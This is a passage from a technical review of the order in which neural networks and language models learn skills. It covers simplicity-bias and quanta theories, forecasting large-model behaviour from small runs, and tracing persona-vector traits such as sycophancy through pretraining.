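An order that appears in many separate runs could still change in a model larger than any researchers have checked. Theory can help predict whether it will, because an explanation of why an order arises also implies what would change it. In some theories, the order comes from the training data, and model size has little or no effect on it. In others, size determines which skills a model learns at all, or a change of optimizer or data can reverse the order.

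### Strong patterns before weak ones

Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. The n-gram phases are an example, since the frequencies of single words are simpler than the frequencies of five-word sequences.

The clearest explanation comes from linear networks, which have several layers but only output weighted sums of their inputs. Such a network learns a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. The table can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, s. In a table of the properties of living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong pattern and the difference between robins and canaries a weak one.

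Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show why the strong patterns come first. The weights start at a tiny size ε, and the part of them that matches pattern k grows in proportion to e^(s_k·t), where t is training time. When the strongest pattern reaches a size of about 1, pattern k has reached only about

ε^(1 − s_k/s₁)

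With ε = 0.001 and a pattern half as strong as the strongest, this is about 0.03. The network has then learned one pattern almost completely and the other hardly at all. Its loss plateaus near a saddle point, where the loss surface is almost flat, until the next pattern has grown. Training moves from one saddle to the next, and the network learns one more pattern (or several equally strong ones) each time.

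The formula doesn't contain the number of units, so a wider linear network should learn the patterns in the same order and at about the same speed. But in linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, the head that happens to start with the largest weights grows fastest. With more heads, the starting values lie closer together and the plateaus get shorter, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. A much larger model might therefore pass through the same stages too quickly for its checkpoints to show them.

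These derivations apply to two-layer networks with small initial weights and very small training steps. Large random initial weights generally remove the stages. For deep networks with a standard nonlinearity, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves a related bias, but only for the escape from the first saddle. The theory is also hard to apply to skills. Liu and colleagues point out that it defines simplicity for mathematical functions, which doesn't measure how complex a task such as translation is.

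The order also depends on the optimizer, even when the data and model size are the same. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Under gradient descent, a linear network learns a pattern of strength s after a time proportional to 1/s, so it learns stronger patterns first. A simplified version of Muon reverses this order. It makes all patterns grow at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to grow, and the time is proportional to √s. A pattern four times as strong as another takes a quarter as long to learn with gradient descent but twice as long with simplified Muon.

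The researchers found a related effect in a small nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. Each training image also had a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. The network ended up relying more on the digit's shape when trained with gradient descent, and more on the pixel when trained with Muon. Most of the open suites used Adam or a close variant, which the theory doesn't cover, so nobody can yet use it to predict how much a switch from Adam to Muon would change the order in a language model.

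### Common skills before rare ones

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory that deals with skills directly. They suppose that predicting text requires a large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others because they are useful more often, and a well-trained model learns them in that order. The theory also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum is useful on a share of tokens

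p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

The loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta then exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^−α. This fits the smooth fall in average loss. It would also explain why loss can be used to compare training progress across models, since two models with equal loss would have learned the same quanta.

In the simplest version, a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples, τ, to learn any skill. If a skill is relevant to a fraction f of tokens, the model learns it after training on τ/f tokens. Suppose τ is 10,000 and consider two skills, closing brackets and balancing chemical equations.

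| Skill | Relevant examples | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | One in 10⁴ tokens | 10⁸ |
| Balancing equations | One in 10⁶ tokens | 10¹⁰ |
| Balancing equations, after a thousandfold enrichment | One in 10³ tokens | 10⁷ |

With the original data, the model learns to close brackets first, and it needs 100 times as many tokens to learn to balance chemical equations. If the developers add enough chemistry to make the equations a thousand times more common, a model of the same size learns to balance them first.

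A larger model would reverse the original order only if the number of examples needed for equations fell by a factor over 100 times larger than the factor for brackets. If it needed a tenth as many examples of every skill, it would learn both skills ten times sooner and in the same order. The order of skills with very different frequencies should therefore be fairly stable, while skills of similar frequency could swap easily. The frequency of most basic skills probably differs by much less than a thousandfold between ordinary data mixtures, which may be why Amber and the code-heavy Crystal learned Liu and colleagues' tasks in similar orders.

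In the theory, model size limits how many quanta a model can learn. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger can learn ten times as many. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the losses of Pythia models, so the rarest quantum the larger model learns would be about 12 times rarer than the rarest one the smaller model learns. This is close to the factor of 14 implied by Gu and colleagues' measurements on invented biographies. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of quanta. In both versions, small and large models follow the same sequence, and the large model gets further along it.

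Michaud and colleagues tested the order of learning only on an artificial problem. They trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to compute whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, and the networks learned them roughly from the most common to the rarest. But all the subtasks were equally difficult, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a common skill is hard and a rare one is easy.

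For language models, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they affected the weights of the smallest Pythia model, and treated each group as a quantum. Group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This supports the assumed power law but doesn't test learning order. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than just one, which the theory can explain only if several quanta contribute to each of those tokens. The researchers call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption.

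Other theories keep the idea of separate skills but change how a model learns them. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), models learn quanta gradually and in parallel. This agrees better with Evanson and colleagues' finding that almost all their grammar tests began to improve within the first 300 steps. If skills develop in parallel, their order depends more on the threshold researchers choose for counting a skill as learned. In the "Domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), finishing one skill sets off rapid learning of the next.

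Michaud and colleagues also treat quanta as independent, although they suggest that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* shows how much dependencies could matter. It conjectures, and proves for some two-layer networks, that the time to learn a function of a few relevant inputs among d is roughly

d^max(leap, 2)

The leap is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to learn at once. A function that depends only on the product of three inputs has a leap of 3. If the function also has a term for one of those inputs and a term for the product of that input and a second, the leap falls to 1. With 1,000 inputs, learning takes on the order of 10⁹ steps without the extra terms and 10⁶ with them. Worked solutions in the training data might similarly help a model learn a multi-step skill earlier, even if the final problem is no more common.

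### Wider networks on the same path

Both of these explanations predict which skills should come first. A different argument is that networks of different widths should behave alike throughout training, whatever order they learn skills in. This requires a suitable parametrization, which is a rule for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as the network gets wider. The usual choice is the maximal update parametrization (μP), which keeps the network's internal features changing at a similar rate at every width. Training should then approach a fixed limit as the width grows.

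Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how wide real networks must be to get close to this limit. They compared predictions on individual examples as well as average loss. This makes their evidence more relevant to the order in which networks learn skills, because two networks that give the same answers at every step must also pass every test at the same step.

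On a simple image task, networks only 128 channels wide matched wider ones for a full pass through five million images, but transformers trained on language needed a width of about 4,000 to match wider ones for one pass through WikiText-103, a collection of roughly 100 million words. The loss curves of GPT-2 models trained on web text matched early in training and then separated, and those of the wider models stayed together longer.

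Part of the gap comes from random differences in the initial weights, and averaging the predictions of several narrow networks removes that part. But the averaged predictions were still worse than those of one wide network. To explain the rest of the gap, Vyas and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose loss is

L(t) = Σ c_k² · e^(−2λ_k·t)

Here λ_k is the speed at which the network learns component k of the task, and c_k is how much of the task lies in that component. The speeds hardly changed with width, but in narrow networks more of the task lay in slow components. If this shift affects some skills more than others, narrow networks could learn those skills disproportionately late, which could change the order.

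The argument is strongest for the start of training, where it supports the idea that large models also go through the n-gram phases. It is much weaker for skills that appear after trillions of tokens. Vyas and colleagues state that their claim holds only when training time is fixed as width increases, but frontier developers increase both. Their claim also does not cover depth.

### Loss curves with a common shape

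Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, consider the case in which model size and training time grow together. They trained each model for the number of tokens that gives the lowest loss for its compute. Then they rescaled its loss curve:

ℓ(x) = [L(x·T) − L₀] / [L(T) − L₀]

Here T is the length of the run in tokens, x is the fraction completed, and L₀ is the loss that scaling cannot remove. After rescaling, the curves for different model sizes overlapped almost exactly, which the researchers call collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves varied less across model sizes than the original curves varied across random seeds for a single model size.

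The derivation starts from a loss law of the same form as the one in the first section, a constant plus one term that falls with tokens and one that falls with parameters. Call the exponents of those terms μ and ν. At the best balance of tokens and parameters, the token term is always r = ν/μ times the parameter term. Model size then cancels out of the rescaled curve:

ℓ(x) = (r·x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

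With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, μ = 0.366 and ν = 0.348, the reducible part of the loss is about 14% above its final value halfway through the run for every model size. The formula behind this figure assumes a constant learning rate, but Qiu and colleagues give an approximate argument that other schedules change the loss curve in the same way at every size.

They tested transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on image data and chess games. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the result to language models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range of compute. They also trained a family of models, Celerity, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed only when all model sizes shared the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter, and optimizer timescale, which measures the share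 of the run that the optimizer's running average covers. Meta's Llama 2 models did not meet these conditions, and their curves did not collapse. OPT and Pythia don't meet them either, because each suite trained every model size on the same number of tokens. Much of the evidence about learning order therefore comes from model families that don't meet the theory's conditions.

Even if the models' loss curves collapsed perfectly onto one curve, that would reveal little about individual skills, because the average loss can't show which of two equally useful skills a model learned first. Collapse supports a common order only if we assume that a model's loss determines its skills. Testing checkpoints from a model family like Celerity on Liu and colleagues' 91 tasks would show whether models whose loss curves collapse also learn skills in the same order.

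### Competition for capacity

In the quanta model, a skill that doesn't fit in a small model is missing entirely. Gu and colleagues' theory explains what gets left out by treating a fully trained model as if it had a fixed amount of capacity and used each unit where it reduces the loss most.

Suppose that the training data mixes web text with biographies. Each additional unit of capacity used for web text reduces the loss by less than the one before, while every unit used for biographies reduces it by 2. In a small model, even the last unit used for web text reduces the loss by 5, so no capacity goes to biographies. A larger model can use more capacity for web text until the reduction per unit falls to 2, and then it starts to learn biographies. A small increase in size can therefore add a whole new kind of knowledge. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds when they replaced the biographies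 with a reasoning task in which the model had to calculate the slope of a line between two points.

Their results also show limits to the quanta model's rule that learning time is proportional to 1/f. In 70-million-parameter models, the rule held while biographies made up more than about 40% of the data. Below that share, training times rose much faster. At 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve predicted. Limited capacity may therefore make a rare skill appear far later in a small model than its frequency suggests.

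Huang and colleagues add that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns first, because tasks also differ in complexity. In their theory, each task has several components, and the model learns components in order of usefulness. For example, if a common but complex task has components with usefulness 10, 3 and 1, and a rarer, simpler task has components with usefulness 5 and 4, the model starts the common task first but finishes the rare one first. Which task it learns first then depends on the score at which a task counts as learned. A model that can learn only three components never finishes the common task.

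In both theories, a larger model mostly adds to what a smaller one learns. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) similarly conjecture, in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, that a model's finite resources limit the finest structure it can learn from its data. Competition for capacity could still reverse the order of learning in two ways.

A larger model might find a way to carry out a skill that takes less capacity, perhaps because it has more layers, and so learn that skill earlier relative to others. Models might also have to learn each skill whole or not at all. Suppose one skill takes 2 units of capacity and reduces the loss by 5, while another takes 4 units and reduces it by 8. A model with 3 units can fit only the smaller skill, one with 4 units does best to learn only the larger skill, and one with 6 units can learn both. The smaller skill would disappear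 and then return as models grew. Xia and colleagues found that larger OPT models had learned nearly everything the smaller ones had, which suggests that this is uncommon.

Gu and colleagues' theory describes finished models, so it doesn't predict when during training a model learns something. It best supports the expectation that some steps will be missing in small models.

### When the data or the objective changes

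All of these theories assume training on one fixed distribution of data. Mid-training breaks this assumption, and the bracket example shows how much that could matter. After a billion tokens of the original mixture, a model has seen only 1,000 of the 10,000 equations it needs. If the developers then switch to the enriched mixture, it sees the other 9,000 in just nine million tokens. It learns to balance equations after 1.009 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, before every skill it would otherwise have learned in between.

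Even reordering the same kind of data can help one skill and harm another, and the effect can depend on model size. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with several planned orders in models of 14 to 410 million parameters. An order based on verb variety raised final accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. An order based on word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers (phrases such as "at least") by about 14 points. These are final scores, so they don't show when each model learned the constructions.

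Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the objective. How much training a skill gets now depends on which problems the developers set and how often the model's own attempts succeed, rather than on how often the skill appears in ordinary text. A large model that solves 10% of a set of problems gets useful feedback from the start, while a small model that solves none may get almost none. The two models effectively train on different data even if the developers give them the same problems.

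### Which theories allow a reversal

Width consistency makes the strongest prediction, that models learn the same things in the same order and at the same time, but it applies only to sufficiently wide networks early in training. Saddle-to-saddle learning in linear networks also predicts the same order if the data and optimizer are the same. The quanta model predicts the same order on fixed data, and the same skills at equal loss. Loss-curve collapse supports only a common order at equal loss, and only if loss determines ability. Competition for capacity makes a reversal possible, and changing the data, objective or optimizer can reverse the order at any size.

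| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Saddle-to-saddle learning | With the same data and optimizer, wider networks consistently learn a weak pattern before a strong one |
| Quanta model | Models of different sizes reach the same loss on the same data with different sets of skills |
| Width consistency | Differences between networks early in training grow as the networks get wider |
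| Loss-curve collapse | Rescaled curves drift apart with size even though the training settings match |
| Competition for capacity | A small model learns the skills it was missing after longer training on the same mixture, with no loss of other skills |
| Reversal through changed data | Making a rare skill a thousand times more common leaves its place in the order unchanged |

Weak evidence against the quanta model already exists in the specially generated passages on which Xia and colleagues' OPT models disagreed at equal perplexity.

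## Forecasting large models from small ones and from early checkpoints

Most of these theories explain an order that researchers had already seen. A forecast made before a larger model trains is a stricter test, because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. After a run, a researcher can still choose the threshold, the measure of training progress, the list of tasks and the rule for tasks that a model never learned. These choices can change the result. Liu and colleagues, for example, found much weaker agreement with relative thresholds. If two orders are unrelated and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a match by luck, someone who tries 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one match.

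Biderman and colleagues write that AI researchers rarely say what they expect of a model before training it, with pretraining loss as the main exception. They contrast this with a prediction Darwin made in 1862, after he examined an orchid from Madagascar. Its nectar lay at the end of a spur almost 30 centimetres long, so he predicted that a moth with a tongue of that length must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

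In many published forecasts, researchers fit a rule to small models and check it on a larger model that already exists but that they left out of the fit. This is a fairer test than fitting the rule to all the models at once, though researchers could still try several rules and report the best one.

### Loss and average scores

The best-known early forecast of loss appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, its developers predicted the final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They fitted the curve

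L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used. The forecast was accurate. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the largest of the small models took about 2 × 10²¹, a tenth as much as Pythia-12B. Today, a forecast across the same 10,000-fold gap could use runs of 10²³ operations to predict the loss of a run of 10²⁷. Several open suites include runs of 10²³ operations, but outsiders can't use them to make this forecast because the small models have to share the large model's recipe.

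Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested how far such forecasts reach in open models. Using small runs, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. They then predicted benchmark errors from the loss:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ are fitted to smaller models. The fit predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. The extrapolation spans only a factor of 20 partly because the fit needs models good enough to score above chance. Gadre and colleagues also kept only tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance, which excludes abilities that appear later.

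They found individual tasks hard to predict. This limits what their method can reveal about order, because a forecast of average performance can be right even when it hides large errors on individual tasks that cancel out. Someone who wants to know whether translation comes before arithmetic needs a separate forecast for each.

### Which passages a model will memorize

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which individual passages of training data the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize, using smaller Pythia models and early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter one. Such predictions matter because a developer may want to be sure that a model won't recite particular passages, such as those containing personal details. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model,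 given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

The study measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages the predictor memorized that the final model also memorized. Recall is the share of passages the final model memorized that the predictor also memorized. Recall matters more here because a missed passage can spoil the full run, while a false alarm may waste a small test run.

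| Predictor | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, finished | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia-410M, finished | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B, finished | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Pythia-12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, finished | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| Pythia-12B, later checkpoint | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B, finished | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
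| Pythia-12B, later checkpoint | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| Pythia-12B, late checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

In this table, finished smaller models had better recall than checkpoints of the large model that took about the same compute to train. The 1.4-billion-parameter model identified more passages than the earliest checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model while using less compute. An early draft of the study reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues still cites the study as showing that intermediate checkpoints predict better than smaller finished models, but the corrected figures don't support this. Partly trained large models did better only when the test used less than about 1% of the final run's compute.

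The comparison between checkpoints isn't perfectly even, because it used only the first 23 million training sequences, the only ones the earliest checkpoint had seen. Pythia's developers had predicted that models would memorize passages more readily if they appeared late in training. Their first test found that position had no effect, so the researchers expected the restriction to make no difference, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. This effect of position also complicates the 2023 study's advice to place sensitive passages early, where a checkpoint can give a warning, because moving a passage may change whether the model memorizes it.

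Recall was low because the small models memorized too few passages. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of passages the predictor memorized as a share of the number the final model memorized, which is about 21% for Pythia-70M and 60% for Pythia-1.4B. Even with perfect precision, Pythia-70M could not have identified more than 21% of the final model's memorized passages. As with skills, the larger model also memorized most of what a smaller one had, and much more. By the end of training, however, the 12-billion-parameter model had lost about 8% of the passages it could recite at its earliest checkpoint.

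The exact-match rule makes some of these results fragile. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce memorization for 10 to 20% of the passages they sampled from the 2023 study's list. Only a small share of tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

They had more success with early prediction. For each model size they took 128 passages, half of which the finished model had memorized. At each checkpoint they measured the loss on the passage, how sensitive that loss was to changes in the weights, and whether training on other text would tend to erase the passage. A simple classifier combining these measures was right 90.6% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, 7% of the way through training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model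 it was right 88.3% of the time.

The task behind those figures is easier than the one that gave 50% recall. If only one passage in 100 were memorized, and the classifier were right 90% of the time on both memorized and other passages, only one in 12 of the passages it flagged would be memorized. Eichin and colleagues also fitted the classifier to outcomes from the same finished run, whereas a developer would have to fit it to a smaller run and hope that it still worked. It might not, because predictions from loss alone were right 84.4% of the time at 1 billion parameters but only 77.3% at 6.9 billion. With 128 passages, chance could explain this difference, but Eichin and colleagues plausibly suggest that memorized passages stand out less in larger models because those models also predict ordinary text well.

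In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the loss on memorized passages levelled off around step 5,000, at about the same time as scores on the BLiMP grammar test. Verbatim memory therefore seems to develop alongside grammar, at least for passages that the final model retains.

### Changes in the training data

Much of the evidence about what causes a learning order comes from changing the training data of small models, as Chan and colleagues did with country names. This evidence is useful for forecasting only if the same change affects a large model similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes, from 40 to 760 million parameters, on each of ten training sets and measured their losses on six collections of test text. Six of the training sets came from single sources such as Wikipedia,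 and automatic selection methods produced the other four.

Changes that helped the 57-million-parameter model generally also helped the 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. The agreement held even on some tests where the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing. Researchers may therefore be able to use a small model to test whether a data source helps with a skill long before the model can perform that skill, which is encouraging for forecasting late abilities.

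The smallest model, with 1/370 of the largest model's compute, was a less reliable predictor. Its losses followed the large model's on four of the six collections, but the correlation was weaker on SQuAD, a reading test, and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On individual questions, the two models agreed well for most of HellaSwag but less well for SQuAD. So changing the data can shift a test's average in the same direction at both sizes while affecting different questions.

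The correlations come from only ten training sets, and training the largest model took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming about 20 tokens per parameter, which is less than 1/300 of the compute used for Pythia-12B. The study supports using small models to choose data, and it makes the causal results of Chan and colleagues somewhat more likely to hold at larger sizes. But it compared finished models, and a data source could lower the final loss of both a small and a large model while speeding up a skill in only one of them.

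### When an ability will appear

Forecasting an ability is hardest when every available model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created a trend by fine-tuning weak models on examples of a task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear at a higher loss, which means earlier in training, and more examples moved it earlier still. By measuring this shift with different amounts of data, they could estimate when the ability would appear with almost no fine-tuning data.

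They described performance with a line that stays flat and then bends upward:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A is the slope afterwards, and E is the loss at the bend. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

To make a forecast, they fitted both formulas to the fine-tuned models and set D to the small number of examples that normally go in a prompt.

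The researchers fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested the forecasts on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The four tasks were MMLU (examination questions), GSM8K (word problems), CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) and CoLA (grammar judgements). On all four, the predicted loss at the bend was within 0.1 of the true value. The researchers then left out more of the later checkpoints to find how early they could have forecast the bend. Successful forecasts reached 4.3 times the compute ahead for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The researchers note that this is far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on abilities its smaller models already had.

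Even this modest range may overstate how far ahead the method can forecast. By the loss formula from the first section, a fourfold increase in compute from 10²² operations lowers the loss by about 0.07, so guessing that an ability will appear immediately could pass the 0.1 test. The method probably does better than that guess, since the formula describes different training data and many of the method's errors were much smaller than 0.1. But comparing the method with the guess would be more convincing than using a fixed tolerance.

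Snell and colleagues also correctly predicted that a second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on different data, would acquire the MMLU ability at a higher loss than the first. This prediction is about which of two model series acquires one ability first. Their forecasts for the four tasks also imply an order in which models acquire skills, but they judged each forecast separately.

Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of the difficult programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. Snell and colleagues estimated that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The estimate assumes the same training data, and they had no larger Llama 2 model on which to check it. Later models from other developers can't test it, since their data and methods differ.

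### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 can't be used to test a forecast of learning order at frontier scale, because they appear to have one point per model rather than several from one run. Cotra and Denain plot the 13 models by release date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the same chart as showing base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one internal model. Neighbouring points can differ in size, data, architecture and training method. If OpenAI continued pretraining an existing model, as some outsiders suspect, two of the points could come from one long run, but the chart does not show which two.

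Anthropic's figures from December have the same limitation, because Kaplan shows the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over the years, not the course of a single run. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. It also lists cases in which ranking finished models by loss gives the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

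OpenAI's record shows how quickly a forecast can fail when the training recipe changes. Extending the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have missed the much faster fall that began in February 2026. The successful GPT-4 forecast avoided this problem by using small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4.

Pachocki also links particular losses to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at between 0.68 and 0.70. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, this range is five or six months of progress beyond 0.76. The forecast does not name the abilities or specify their order, so almost any impressive new result could seem to confirm it.

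### Forecasts of order

The table compares how far these forecasts reached. Its last column shows how far the largest model in each test was from a run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Forecast | Compute of the target run | Target's compute relative to the small runs | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss of GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | At least 10,000 times | 0.7 |
| Final loss, Gadre and colleagues | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 300 times | 4.1 |
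| Average benchmark error, Gadre and colleagues | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 20 times | 4.2 |
| Effect of data changes on loss, Khaddaj and colleagues | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 175 times | 6.2 |
| Memorized passages, with 55% recall | 2.2 × 10²² | 9 times | 3.7 |
| Start of improvement on MMLU, Snell and colleagues | 5 × 10²² | 4.3 times | 3.3 |

No published study appears to have committed to a predicted order of skills before testing it on a larger training run. Chan and colleagues came close when they found three stages in small models and looked for them in OLMo 2. But the OLMo 2 models were already public, and the experiments on small models did not predict which sizes would reach the last stage. Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of held-out tasks, but only from other tasks in the same model.

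An order is also harder to forecast than a single loss, because the errors have to be smaller than the gaps between skills. Suppose two skills appear at losses that differ by g, and that the forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The chance of putting them in the right order is

P = Φ(g / (s√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error of 0.05, a forecast would put two skills separated by 0.1 in the right order 92% of the time, but two separated by 0.02 only 61% of the time. Current methods could probably predict that models learn Du and colleagues' examination questions and word problems after simple common sense, but not which of those two they learn first, because performance on both begins to improve at about the same loss.

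A developer with a series of smaller models could run the missing test at little extra cost. Before the large run, the developer would publish the tasks, the passing score, the checkpoint schedule, the rule for handling skills that appear and disappear, and the predicted order. The forecast would also need a simple baseline, such as a ranking of the tasks by one small model's final scores. Almost anyone would guess that a model learns to copy a word before it learns multi-step arithmetic, so a high rank correlation could reflect only obvious differences in difficulty. If the baseline did just as well as the forecast, studying that small model's checkpoints would have added nothing to the forecast.

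## Character traits and safety-related behaviour during training

Copying and arithmetic have right answers, so researchers can date when a model learns them by when it reaches a passing score. Developers also want to know when a model becomes able to flatter, insult or deceive people, but this is harder to date because these are tendencies rather than tasks. Researchers have traced a few such traits through the pretraining of two open models. The public evidence on frontier models comes from developers' reports on unfinished versions, and most of it concerns later stages of training.

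### How a persona vector works

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a character trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in finished assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to pretraining checkpoints, which can continue a text but haven't learned to follow instructions.

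To find the direction for "evil", they gave the model a description of a man called Alex who enjoys making others suffer, then the start of a situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. The model continued the text. They repeated this with a description of a kind Alex. A second language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it fitted the description, and the researchers kept those that passed 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations:

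v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations at one layer while the model was writing:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and c sets the size of the added vector relative to μ. If μ is 10 and c is 0.5, the researchers add a vector of length 5. They did this on 20 neutral prompts and measured how much the average trait score rose. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made after shuffling the "evil" and "kind" labels had almost no effect. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls.

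If a steering vector increases a trait in a model's output, the model has a usable representation of that trait, but it doesn't necessarily tend to behave that way without steering. Any model that can write a convincing villain, for example, has to represent malice somehow. The fully pretrained OLMo 3 7B averaged 1.6 out of 100 for evil without steering, and adding the vector raised this by about 13 points.

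### Four traits in two open runs

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. In OLMo 3 7B, they found the first usable vectors 0.22% of the way through training, at about 13 billion tokens. At the two earlier checkpoints, the model's text was incoherent or did not express the traits. By 21 billion tokens, the effect of steering was obvious. The model normally continued the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" with a bland remark about making things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of competitors was to kill them.

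The directions may have formed before 13 billion tokens, because the method can't find them until the model writes fluently enough to portray Alex. Several traits could therefore seem to appear together only because the model became fluent. Giving every checkpoint the same ready-made stories and comparing the activations would avoid this problem. The 0.22% figure is also small largely because the run was long, since the same 13 billion tokens would be about 4% of a Pythia run.

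The earliest vectors partly resembled those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. They could still steer the finished assistant, though vectors from later checkpoints worked better. The directions changed most at the start and then settled. But only four of the 17 checkpoints fall between 400 billion and 5.9 trillion tokens, so the study could easily have missed brief reversals like those Wen and colleagues found in other behaviour, including in their tests of emergent misalignment.

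The order in which the traits appear is less certain than their early appearance. The evil vector reached its full steering effect by about 13 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is common and simple in web text whereas humour takes more skill, but they leave the link to the training data for later work. They also steered humour at a different layer from the other three traits and less strongly (c = 0.3 instead of 0.5), which could account for some of the gap.

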